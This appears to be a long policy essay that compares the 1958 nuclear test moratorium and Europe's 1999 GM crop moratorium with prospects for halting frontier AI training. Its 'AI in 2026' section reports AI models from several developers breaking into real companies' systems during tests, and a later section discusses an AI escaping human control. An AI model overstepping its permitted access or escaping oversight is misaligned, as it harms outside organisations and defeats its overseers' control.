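On 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected it to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the force was 15 million tons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout came down on inhabited atolls to the east. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders, but those on Rongelap and Utrik waited about two days, and many later developed thyroid disease.

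The Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was fishing 14 miles outside the danger area that the US Navy had declared. Ash fell on it for hours. Later estimates put the crew's radiation doses at 1.7 to 6 gray. Natural sources outside the body deliver about a thousandth of a gray in a year. The boat took two weeks to reach its home port, and by then the men had burns and nausea and were losing their hair. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The National Security Archive attributes his death to liver ailments that radiation possibly aggravated, while Burr and Montford write that radiation certainly played a role.

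The US government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year, so the world learned what Bravo had done when the boat returned. Strauss, speaking for the Atomic Energy Commission, said in public that the islanders were "well and happy" and that the boat must have been inside the danger area. Wittner recounts in *How Japan Learned About* (2012) that Strauss privately called the boat a "Red spy outfit". The CIA investigated the spying theory at his request and rejected it.

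Protest came quickly. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on tests. On 20 April the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests in their islands. In May a group of housewives in the Suginami district of Tokyo began collecting signatures against hydrogen bombs, carrying the forms in their shopping baskets. By Wittner's count, they and their imitators had 32 million signatures by 1955, equal to about a third of the Japanese population. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment* gives 20 million by the end of that year.

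Bravo meets all four criteria. It had injured people, nobody could offer another cause for the injuries, the victims were fishermen and villagers, and more tests were coming. The same series included five further explosions by the middle of May.

But the tests went on for another four and a half years. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against a moratorium in April 1954 because they thought the political benefit would soon fade, while the Soviet Union could use the pause to catch up and then break the agreement. Visible harm had made testing more politically damaging, but it had not changed what the Chiefs thought they would lose by stopping.

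### What people knew by 1958

Between Bravo and the halt, the harm that most Americans heard about was contaminated milk. Stevenson made an issue of it in his 1956 campaign. The US Public Health Service then sampled milk around five cities and reported in 1958 that St. Louis had the highest level of strontium-90, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014). The agency added that drinking this milk for a lifetime would give a person only a quarter of the safe dose. Many scientists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, doubted that any dose was safe. In January 1958, Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by 9,235 scientists.

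A month later Pauling debated Teller on a San Francisco television station. Teller said that nobody had proved fallout dangerous, and that any danger was small compared with that of a nuclear war. He had written that worldwide fallout was about as bad for a person's health as being an ounce overweight. *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, a historical post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, concludes that Pauling was right about the health effects but that medicine would need years to show it.

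Research has shown only roughly how much harm fallout from nuclear tests caused. Burr and Montford report that a 2001 US government study tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 American deaths. Simon, Bouville and Land describe a small but significant increase in thyroid cancer, leukaemia and some other tumours. In 2017 an economist estimated that fallout had caused between 395,000 and 695,000 American deaths by 1973. The estimates differ so widely because doctors cannot tell whether fallout caused a particular case of leukaemia or whether it would have happened anyway.

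Before 1958, the harm that recurred and reached everybody was contamination, which instruments could measure and trace. The illness it might cause was still a forecast. Bravo had made people sick, and the contaminated milk gave parents in Missouri a reason to think that they and their children were in the same position as the fishermen, though much less badly off. Nuclear testing passes the four tests because the public connected the sickness from Bravo with the contamination in the milk.

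The fourth test needs a qualification, because a halt in nuclear testing could promise families relief only after a delay. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk kept rising after the halt, from 18.5 picocuries in January 1959 to 25 by October (a picocurie is about two atomic decays a minute), as debris from earlier explosions was still coming down.

### The St. Louis baby teeth

Popular histories often give children's teeth a good part of the credit for ending the tests. In August 1958, the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* that researchers use milk teeth to measure strontium exposure. The crown of a milk tooth forms around the time of birth and barely changes afterwards, so it records the strontium in the diet at that time. Bone would also work, but researchers could get it only from the dead, whereas children shed their milk teeth naturally.

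The Committee for Nuclear Information started collecting baby teeth in December 1958. Schools, libraries, dentists, scout troops and children's television programmes handed out forms or asked for teeth, and each donor got a button reading "I gave my tooth to science". Every tooth came with a card about the child. Volunteers sorted the teeth by type, month and place of birth, and whether the child had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. A laboratory then crushed them in batches and measured strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The survey had collected about 320,000 teeth by the time it ended in 1970, according to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021).

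The relation the laboratory found was a straight line:

tooth = K × milk

Both levels are in picocuries per gram of calcium, and K depends on the kind of tooth. Rosenthal, who ran the laboratory at Washington University, gives a K of 0.63 for the front teeth of bottle-fed children. Milk at 10 picocuries therefore leads to a tooth level of 6.3, and doubling the level in the milk doubles it in the tooth.

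The method had a built-in delay. Children shed their front teeth at about seven, so a tooth that fell out in 1958 held the strontium of about 1951, when testing in Nevada had only just begun. The results came out like this:

| Published | Births compared | Rise in strontium-90 | State of the halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1961 | 1951 and 1954 | Threefold | Test moratorium already over |
| 1963 | 1951 to 1957 | Sevenfold | Year of the Partial Test Ban Treaty |
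| 1969 | 1950 to 1963 | 20- to 80-fold | Six years after the treaty |

The 1961 figures come from *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, a paper in *Science* by Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey. It drew on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. The strontium-90 level rose from 0.188 picocuries in children born in late 1951 to 0.588 in those born three years later. The fiftyfold increase that later accounts quote, including the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, is for children born in 1963, who had not yet shed any baby teeth when the treaty was signed.

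The survey cannot have helped to bring about the 1958 halt in nuclear testing, because the halt began a month before the survey did. The Missouri Encyclopedia is therefore wrong to say that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's decision.

The claim is stronger for 1963, though still modest. Alvarez and Mangano report that Reiss's results went to Kennedy's science adviser, who discussed them with the president. Her husband Eric, also a physician, testified to the Senate in August 1963. By then the negotiators had settled the text, so his evidence could help only with ratification. Barry Commoner, a biologist, recalled that letters from parents won the senators over because the writers could spell "strontium-90" and explain what it did, but he had helped to found the committee and was hardly a neutral witness. Knox (2025) goes further in *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear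 Testing in the United States*, writing that evidence of this type ultimately convinced leaders to sign, though this explanation leaves out Kennedy's other motives.

Collecting the teeth may have mattered more than the findings. In the spring of 1960, more than a year before there were results to publish, St. Louis families mailed in 10,000 teeth in one month. Each family had been told that fallout from the bomb tests might be in their child's teeth, and found this believable enough to send one in.

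### GM crops and borrowed fear

GM crops do not meet the first condition. Europe had a series of trigger events in the late 1990s, but none involved harm from a GM crop on the market. Nobody could name a person made ill by an approved GM food, then or later.

The first was mad cow disease, or BSE, a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other cattle. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, but on 20 March 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a deadly form of the disease from eating it. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but when the first shipments of GM soya arrived that autumn, officials and scientists were again telling shoppers not to worry.

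Then, in February 1997, the public learned of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Her cloning made it easy to believe that biologists were remaking nature without first asking anyone else, although it had nothing to do with genetically modified food or crops.

The third event did concern GM food. Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, had fed rats potatoes modified to make lectin, a protein that can protect plants from insects. On 10 August 1998 he appeared on the British television programme *World in Action*, said that he would not eat GM potatoes, and called it "very, very unfair" to use the public as guinea pigs. The next day there was a demand in the House of Commons for a moratorium on sales of GM food. The day after that, the institute's director, who had praised Pusztai in a press release, suspended him. This chronology is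 from *The Independent*, which also reports that an audit in October cleared him of fraud but found that his data did not support his conclusions.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in May 1999. It said that nobody could draw general conclusions about GM food from these experiments, however skilfully done, and that regulators had to assess each food separately, according to edie's *Royal Society rejects Pusztai's GM research*. *The Lancet* published part of the work that October against the advice of some of its reviewers. The Society's president, Aaron Klug, objected that the study used too few rats and controlled their diets poorly. The GM potatoes contained less protein than ordinary ones, but no comparison group had eaten a low-protein diet, as edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research* reports. Poor nutrition could therefore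 have caused the effects that Pusztai attributed to the genetic modification.

*The Lancet*'s editor, Richard Horton, defended publication by arguing that after the BSE crisis, people distrusted reassurance from scientists and wanted an open debate (BBC, 1999).

Horton's point is close to the social amplification of risk, an idea that Roger Kasperson and colleagues set out in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 1988. Most people learn of a hazard secondhand, from reporters, officials, scientists and campaigners, who select some details and drop others. They then judge the people in charge as well as how many people were hurt. If they decide that those in charge cannot be trusted, alarm spreads to other products under the same people's control, and shops and governments react to the alarm. The same process can also reduce alarm, so that a serious hazard such as radon gas in houses gets little attention.

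Something similar happened with GM food. The BSE crisis had discredited the people who vouched for the safety of Europe's food. Newspapers wrote more and more about the risks of GM crops, and shoppers could not easily see the benefits. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose by more than ten percentage points in most EU countries. Strauss's denials had a similar effect in 1954, though the nuclear test had also released a great deal of radiation.

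Of the three events, BSE has a better claim to credit than Pusztai's case. BSE came before all the national bans and frightened beef-eaters across the continent. The first bans came more than a year before anyone outside Pusztai's field had heard of him, and Britain, where his case drew the most attention, was not among the five countries that blocked approvals.

Europe did not need an injury from a GM crop to call a halt; perceived danger was enough. That does not show that no injury of any kind was needed, because BSE had killed people and some of that fear carried over to GM food.

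### AI in 2026

Several AI incidents of 2026 pass the first two tests more clearly than strontium-90 did. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be simulations. Its review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), found that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, but also that the models had been reckless. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported that Google's model had entered three companies' systems. Counting OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face in July,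 four leading developers had such incidents in one summer.

The developers themselves confirmed that their models were responsible, whereas Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had played down the harm from nuclear fallout. The incidents were warning shots because they showed that the technology could harm strangers without anyone intending it.

The break-ins have not been much of a trigger event. The victims were organisations, and people find a break-in at a company hard to picture and soon forget it. The quickest organised response came from the AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", who understood the break-ins professionally. Sanders and Casar announced their bill while Anthropic was still making its disclosures, though that does not prove the break-ins prompted it. Nobody has carried a petition about them round a shopping district. The break-ins did recur,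 but each developer can say that it has fixed the fault in its testing, which the Atomic Energy Commission could never say about fallout.

Harm to children is closer to the Lucky Dragon case, because the victims are identifiable and have families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. In 2024 another parent had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Any parent can understand such cases, but a court has to separate the chatbot's role from everything else in a child's life.

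The deadliest case, and the one in which AI's role is least clear, is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, whose AI-enabled targeting system the US military used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

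Job losses fail mainly on the second test. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole labour market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption. Both findings can be true, since young programmers are a small part of the workforce. But a graduate who gets no interviews cannot tell whether AI, high interest rates or a cautious employer is to blame, much as a leukaemia patient in 1960 could not tell whether fallout had caused the disease.

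### Training new models or using old ones

Even a harm that passed all four tests would help a moratorium on frontier AI training only if people blamed it on training. In the nuclear case, the explosions that campaigners wanted to stop directly produced the fallout.

Most of the visible AI harms come from models that already exist. An employer who replaces junior staff with AI uses a product already on sale, and could keep doing so even if all training stopped. Chatbots that harm teenagers and targeting software are also already in use. A halt to training might keep these harms from growing, but it would not undo them. Of the current demands, only the civil society call would apply to them, because it covers deployment and sale.

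A campaign that relies on a visible harm is likely to get that harm removed, and may get nothing else. Governments and companies tend to try narrower remedies than a moratorium first. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and in late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Neither step restricted model training. Similarly, after the 1963 treaty dealt with the fallout from nuclear testing, the weapons programmes continued for decades with much less public attention.

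The break-ins are the harm that best supports a halt to training, because they happened while developers were testing what their models could do, in at least one case before any release. A critic can still reply that developers should seal their tests better.

### If the harm comes too late

Many people who want a moratorium fear that developers will build a system they cannot control. This has not happened, but if they are right, waiting for visible harm may be fatal. Engineers can contain and explain away the failures of a system too weak to escape human control, but a stronger system might first reveal that it can escape by escaping, when nobody could order a halt. Some people on both sides of the debate conclude that a moratorium is very unlikely without a disaster, and its supporters add that humanity might not recover from it.

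Fallout gave much clearer early warning. The strontium in teeth rose in step with the strontium in milk, so people could judge from a small dose what a larger one would be like, and they had time to act. Nobody has found a comparable relationship between this summer's break-ins and a loss of control, and there may not be one.

The European moratorium is the best reply to this argument. Fear fed by events elsewhere led five governments to block a technology that had not hurt anyone. If the same can happen with AI, campaigners need a trigger event rather than a catastrophe, and AI need not have caused it. A possible trigger came in November 2026, when, within a week, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The authorities and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link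 between the failures. People still talked about AI, and the Associated Press found an indirect connection in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026): organisations are rushing to repair flaws that AI has discovered, and hasty repairs can cause failures.

The reply has limits. The GM food that Europeans feared could be in their next meal, whereas loss of control is remote from anything most people do with a chatbot. More than a billion people use AI, and a product that works every day reassures them. Repeated warning shots in which nobody gets hurt could also reassure people that such incidents pass. And a campaign cannot arrange its own trigger event. European activists had been questioning the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, but most of the public ignored them until BSE.

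## Public opposition and allies in office

Fear of a technology changes policy only when enough people share it, they care about it more than about competing worries, and someone in government will act on it. Polls mostly measure how many people share the fear. Campaigners who quote polls often write as if the results also showed that the other two conditions were met.

### A popular test ban and a lost election

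In 1957 and 1958, 63 percent of Americans favoured a test ban, a modest majority by international standards. Wittner cites polls in which 76 percent of Britons backed an agreement to end tests and 89 percent of Japanese wanted a worldwide ban on testing and making nuclear weapons. In New Delhi, 90 percent thought the United States should stop testing on its own, which would have required no sacrifice from India. Polls in eight more countries in late 1957 all found majorities who thought hydrogen bomb tests were harmful to future generations. The figure in France was 73 percent, but the French government still went on to test its first bomb.

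Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, tried to work out how large a majority has to be. He compared more than 500 surveys with what the US government did about four arms control initiatives between 1945 and 1980, one of them the test ban, and arrived at a scale:

- below 50 percent, support rarely influences decisions;
- from 50 to 59 percent, a popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening;
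- from 60 to 69 percent, it influences policy even when powerful officials object;
- from 70 to 79 percent, the government does what the public wants and opponents hold back;
- from 80 percent up, opposition collapses.

The test moratorium fits Graham's scale, since it had 63 percent support and went ahead over the objections of Strauss and the Pentagon. The nuclear freeze, which came after the period Graham studied, does not fit, because it failed with even more support. The scale is probably better as a description of those four cases than as a general law.

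It also leaves out how much people care, and the 1956 presidential election gives some idea of this. Adlai Stevenson first proposed a halt to hydrogen bomb tests in April, returned to it in September and campaigned on it regularly in October. Eisenhower beat him easily. Voters had other concerns, including wars in Egypt and Hungary in the last days of the campaign, so the result does not prove that they wanted the tests. But politicians noticed that the issue was not enough to elect a candidate.

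Voters did not know that Eisenhower had received a very similar proposal from within his own administration. Steiner, in *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, reconstructs the episode from declassified records. On 31 August Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, urged the government to announce a one-year halt to hydrogen bomb and other large tests. Dulles had approved the draft announcement. Even Strauss had conceded in July that "overriding political considerations" could make some limit advisable. The United States would have given up almost nothing, since it planned no tests in the Pacific for well over a year.

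Eisenhower never acted on the proposal, and in October he told the public that a unilateral announcement would be "foolish". Steiner concludes that Eisenhower was unwilling to champion something Stevenson had proposed. Wittner blames resistance from other officials for the lack of progress that autumn. Steiner's explanation is more convincing for this proposal because the main opponent among those officials had already softened. By mid-1957 the administration was itself offering a two-year suspension as part of a wider disarmament deal, although American security interests had not changed.

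Stevenson was a prominent ally, but his support made it embarrassing for the president to agree. Dulles was the ally who mattered in the end. In March 1958, knowing from the CIA that Moscow was about to announce its own halt, he proposed that the United States promise to stop after that year's tests. He told his colleagues that he felt "desperately the need for some important gesture". Strauss and the Defense Department resisted for a few weeks, until Dulles's advisers warned that further testing might leave the country morally isolated. Dulles had not joined the peace movement, but it had helped to create the diplomatic problem that he wanted a halt to solve.

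### Greens in government

Opposition to GM crops rose quickly across Europe between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 percent in France, 33 to 51 percent in Britain and 51 to 81 percent in Greece. France and Greece were among the five governments behind the blocking declaration of June 1999, but Britain, where opponents had only just become a majority, was not.

Unlike the test ban campaigners, opponents of GM crops also had ministers from parties that belonged to their movement. The French and Italian environment ministers, Dominique Voynet and Edo Ronchi, were both Greens. That made it easier for campaigners to get a hearing, but it does not explain the moratorium by itself. Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg took the hard line without Greens in government, while Germany signed the milder declaration even though its environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, who chaired the June meeting, was a Green.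 In Greece, four in five people were opposed, which gave a minister of any party an electoral reason to take the hard line.

Few Europeans seem to have cared enough about GM crops to march. Harrison, in his study of the protests, found no demonstrations in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands. Small groups occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, or pulled up crops in trial fields at night. The crop raids made trials expensive to guard and contributed to a fall in European field trials from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. With a broadly hostile public behind them and sympathetic ministers in several capitals, a few committed people were enough to win a moratorium.

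### What Americans say about stopping AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent in February 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64 percent in late September, from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center. In that survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said so. The summer's break-ins by AI models do not seem to have changed many minds, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys offered slightly different answer choices.

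Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want it to slow down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47 percent, while 30 percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that people want to slow development but not stop it.

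Other questions produce far more support for a halt. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal. The best evidence on why the figures differ is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. In most of its questions, respondents chose between two policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by a similar margin.

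| Question | For a halt | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control: agree or disagree? | 82% | 8% disagree |
| The Sanders–Casar proposal | More than two-thirds | – |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% | 47% slow down |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% | 66% |

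The same public would fall in the top band of Graham's scale based on the first row and in the bottom band based on the last two. The institute made a cleaner comparison on local data centers, wording the ban identically each time. The ban was chosen by 57 percent when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and by 38 percent when the alternative included rules.

Two features of the survey may exaggerate the contrast. Its respondents had volunteered for online panels, whereas AP-NORC recruits people at random, and the standards option listed attractive specifics, such as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons. Still, the 42-point gap between two questions about the same ban is too large for either feature to fully explain. Many people who back a ban do so because the only alternative they are offered is no action.

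The 82 percent in the first row is partly an effect of the format, since people tend to agree with a sensible-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative. But taken literally, the statement would stop any training run meant to produce AI smarter than people, because nobody can yet demonstrate control over such a system. This makes it a moratorium phrased as a safety standard, and the five European environment ministers chose similar phrasing in 1999.

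Rivalry with China complicates public opinion on AI. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported for Fox News that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet 79 percent of Americans told Gallup that it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If both figures are right, most people want both caution and the lead. Opponents of regulation can therefore cite favorable polls too. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, an association of technology companies, found 69 percent of voters concerned that other countries were moving faster. A halt that China did not join would force people to choose between caution and the lead, and none of these poll questions shows which they would choose.

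### How much they care

About 8 in 10 adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026). This is a weak measure of priority, because respondents can say the same about every issue on the list, and about as many said it about protecting workers. In 2023, fewer than one in 200 Americans named AI as the most important political issue, but Medicare and Social Security scored as low, and no American politician thinks voters are indifferent to them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important issue, but that prediction is weak evidence of how they would vote.

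There are signs that public opposition is extending beyond opinion polls. In November, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Concern is also strongest among older people, who vote reliably. Among voters aged 65 and over, 73 percent are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35.

What people fear from AI matters as much as how strongly they fear it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about job losses, including his own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. A politician could satisfy many of these voters with retraining schemes and laws against fraud while companies kept training frontier models as before.

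Neither party has made the issue its own. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither. Until one party clearly supports a halt and the other opposes it, even voters who care a great deal have no easy way to vote for a halt.

### Allies in Washington

Harrison compared AI with GM crops in 2023 and concluded that a lack of political allies was the main thing holding AI protesters back. He could not tell whether any policymaker supported a pause. Sanders has since become the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar, who introduced the bill with him, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Fortune reports that named employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed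 it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher.

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress that received it, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections helps, though probably more with AI regulation in general than with this bill. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) attributes a sharp fall in share prices partly to investors' worry that the result would slow data center construction. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Democratic moderates have shown no interest in a halt. When Sanders proposed his moratorium on data centers in March, senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected it within hours.

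President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. He could veto a moratorium, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. His position is unpopular, with 67 percent disapproving of how he handles AI, but he cannot run again, so any losses at the polls would fall mostly on other Republicans. Eisenhower also faced hostile opinion in his second term, but he had long wanted a test ban for his own reasons, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was pressing for one. Nobody of Dulles's rank in Trump's administration is known to be arguing for a halt.

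The alliance outside Congress is unusually broad. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, brought together labour, religious, conservative and progressive groups. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, has attended the same AI conference as Sanders. This breadth protects the cause from appearing to belong to one party, a problem Stevenson faced in 1956, but it does not provide votes in the Senate.

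Harrison's finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Campaigners now have allies who can put a moratorium on the agenda, as Stevenson did, but none who can order one. The European ministers of 1999 voted on each application themselves, so they did not need to persuade a legislature.

### Money on the other side

The biotechnology industry was a formidable opponent. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, and American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. In 2023, Harrison thought the AI industry was probably not spending more than that on AI policy, but warned that this could change.

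Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. That is nearly as much as the American biotechnology industry spent on lobbying in six years, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the fund's money is for elections.

The AI industry is less united, though. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all endorsed a slowdown. Monsanto's chief executive, by contrast, never warned that his company's seeds might escape human control. These divisions help people who want regulation more than they help a moratorium, because the companies that favour regulation intend to keep training models under it.

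### Is calling for a pause bad politics?

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously think campaigners should stop asking for a halt. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued this in *Press Play To Continue*, shortly after Sanders introduced his data center bill.

His first argument is that support for a pause comes from the left of one party and the populist right of the other, and that proposals backed by this coalition, such as a cap on credit card interest, rarely become law. Moderates avoid them, and a moderate who wants to look sensible about technology can easily do so by condemning the pause.

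Leicht also argues that success could do more harm than failure. People worried about catastrophe are among the weakest members of the coalition, behind those worried about jobs, inequality and the environment, so they would lose the parts they cared about most in the bargaining. Politicians facing an election would pass a domestic moratorium and put off the treaty, and AI development would move to countries where American voters have no influence. Leicht would rather begin with transparency rules and independent audits, then add narrow restrictions as the audits find problems.

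Supporters of a pause usually answer that a radical demand makes a moderate one easier to accept. In Britain, for example, Extinction Rebellion called for net-zero emissions by 2025, and in 2019 Parliament legislated for 2050. Leicht had anticipated this reply and argued that the strategy needs moderates who want a milder version of the same thing. In the spring of 2026 he could find none.

By September, Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible presidential candidates, were taking steps to regulate AI, and the companies' own leaders were asking for a slower pace. Nobody can say how much of this was due to Sanders and how much to the summer's break-ins, but it weakens the claim that calls for a pause would drive moderates away from the subject. The second argument is harder to answer, because the domestic pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start without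 waiting for a treaty.

Campaigners could also pursue a moratorium less openly, by dropping the word "pause" and demanding proof of safety so strict that companies could not supply it soon. English campaigners against new housing seldom call for a ban. They ask for homes that spoil no countryside, and often none are built. The AI Policy Institute's figures suggest that demanding proof of safety would be more popular than a ban. In Europe, both approaches were used together against GM crops, with activists denouncing the crops while ministers asked for labels, so the success of open opposition to GM crops does not rule out the less direct approach.

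The events of 1956 are the best historical evidence for Leicht's view. Steiner thinks Eisenhower would probably have announced a moratorium that year if Stevenson had not campaigned for one. The damage lasted less than two years, since Eisenhower made his offer in August 1958, when he no longer had an election of his own to fight.

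## An actor with the power to block

A politician who supports a halt can deliver one only if their office has the power to stop the activity. A blocking actor is a person or body whose refusal alone can stop an activity. Whether an actor qualifies depends on the activity and the place. For example, Luxembourg's government could keep a GM maize out of Luxembourg, but not out of France.

An actor has the power to block a developer only if the developer cannot get past its refusal by waiting, paying or moving. Many bodies that can say no lack this power. A court that orders a new environmental study delays a project only until the study is finished. A lawsuit raises costs, which may ruin a small firm but hardly troubles one with billions to spend. A town that refuses a factory may only send it to the next town.

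### How the European Union approved a GM crop

Until October 2002, companies had to follow the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990). They could not sell a GM crop without written consent, and consent in one country opened the whole Union. An application went through these steps:

1. The company sends a dossier, with a risk assessment and a proposed label, to the authority of the country where it wants to sell first.
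2. That authority has 90 days to reject the application or forward it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. The clock stops while it waits for further information from the company.
3. The Commission circulates the dossier to the other countries. They have 60 days to object and must give reasons. If nobody objects, the first authority gives its consent.
4. If a country objects and the authorities cannot settle the matter, the Commission drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of national officials. Large countries have more votes than small ones, and the draft needs a qualified majority, which is about 71 percent of the votes. If it gets one, the Commission adopts it.
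5. If the committee does not back the draft, it goes to the ministers of the member countries, meeting as the Council. They also need a qualified majority, and they have three months.
6. If the ministers have not acted by then, the Commission adopts its own proposal.
7. After a favourable decision, the authority that received the original application issues the written consent.

An objection from a single government sent a crop to a vote, so any government could delay approval, but only a large enough group of governments could stop the ministers from approving it.

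Other countries had to admit an approved crop unless they used the safeguard clause, which let a government provisionally ban a product on its own territory if it had "justifiable reasons" to think the product dangerous. The government had to give its reasons to the Commission and the other countries, and the Union was supposed to rule on the ban within three months, using the same sequence of votes, but the bans lasted for years. The Union's scientific committee found no new evidence to support Austria's bans on two kinds of maize, yet Reuters reported in December 1999 that the Commission was unlikely to take Austria to court soon.

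### Thirty votes out of 87

In 1999 the European Union's 15 member governments had 87 votes in the Council. The *Treaty establishing the European Community* lists each country's votes and requires 62 to adopt a Commission proposal. A group with 26 votes could block a proposal, because the rest would have only 61. *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, a table from CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg, also puts the blocking minority at 26 votes.

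The environment ministers' two declarations of June 1999 split the votes like this:

| Position | Governments and votes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Would work to suspend new approvals | France 10, Italy 10, Greece 5, Denmark 3, Luxembourg 2 | 30 |
| Would authorise nothing until someone had shown it to be harmless | Germany 10, Spain 8, Belgium 5, Netherlands 5, Austria 4, Sweden 4, Finland 3 | 39 |
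| Signed neither declaration | United Kingdom 10, Portugal 5, Ireland 3 | 18 |

If all ten other governments had voted for a crop, it would have received 57 votes, five too few. The group of five could have lost either Denmark or Luxembourg and still blocked the crop. It could not have lost Greece, because the crop could then have passed with exactly 62 votes. With its remaining 25 votes, the group could still have delayed a decision, since the Council had agreed in 1994 to look for a wider compromise whenever opponents came close to a blocking minority.

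Governments that abstained to avoid taking sides helped the five. Muñoz explains in *Voting in the Council of the European Union* that under a qualified majority an abstention has the effect of a vote against.

The text of both declarations is in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document from the Danish parliament. The five governments cited the need for tighter rules and for restoring "public and market confidence", without claiming that GM crops had harmed anyone. They promised to act until the Union had adopted rules on labelling and tracing. The seven governments behind the milder statement set a condition that, read literally, was harder to meet. They intended to authorise no GM product until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment, which no study can fully prove.

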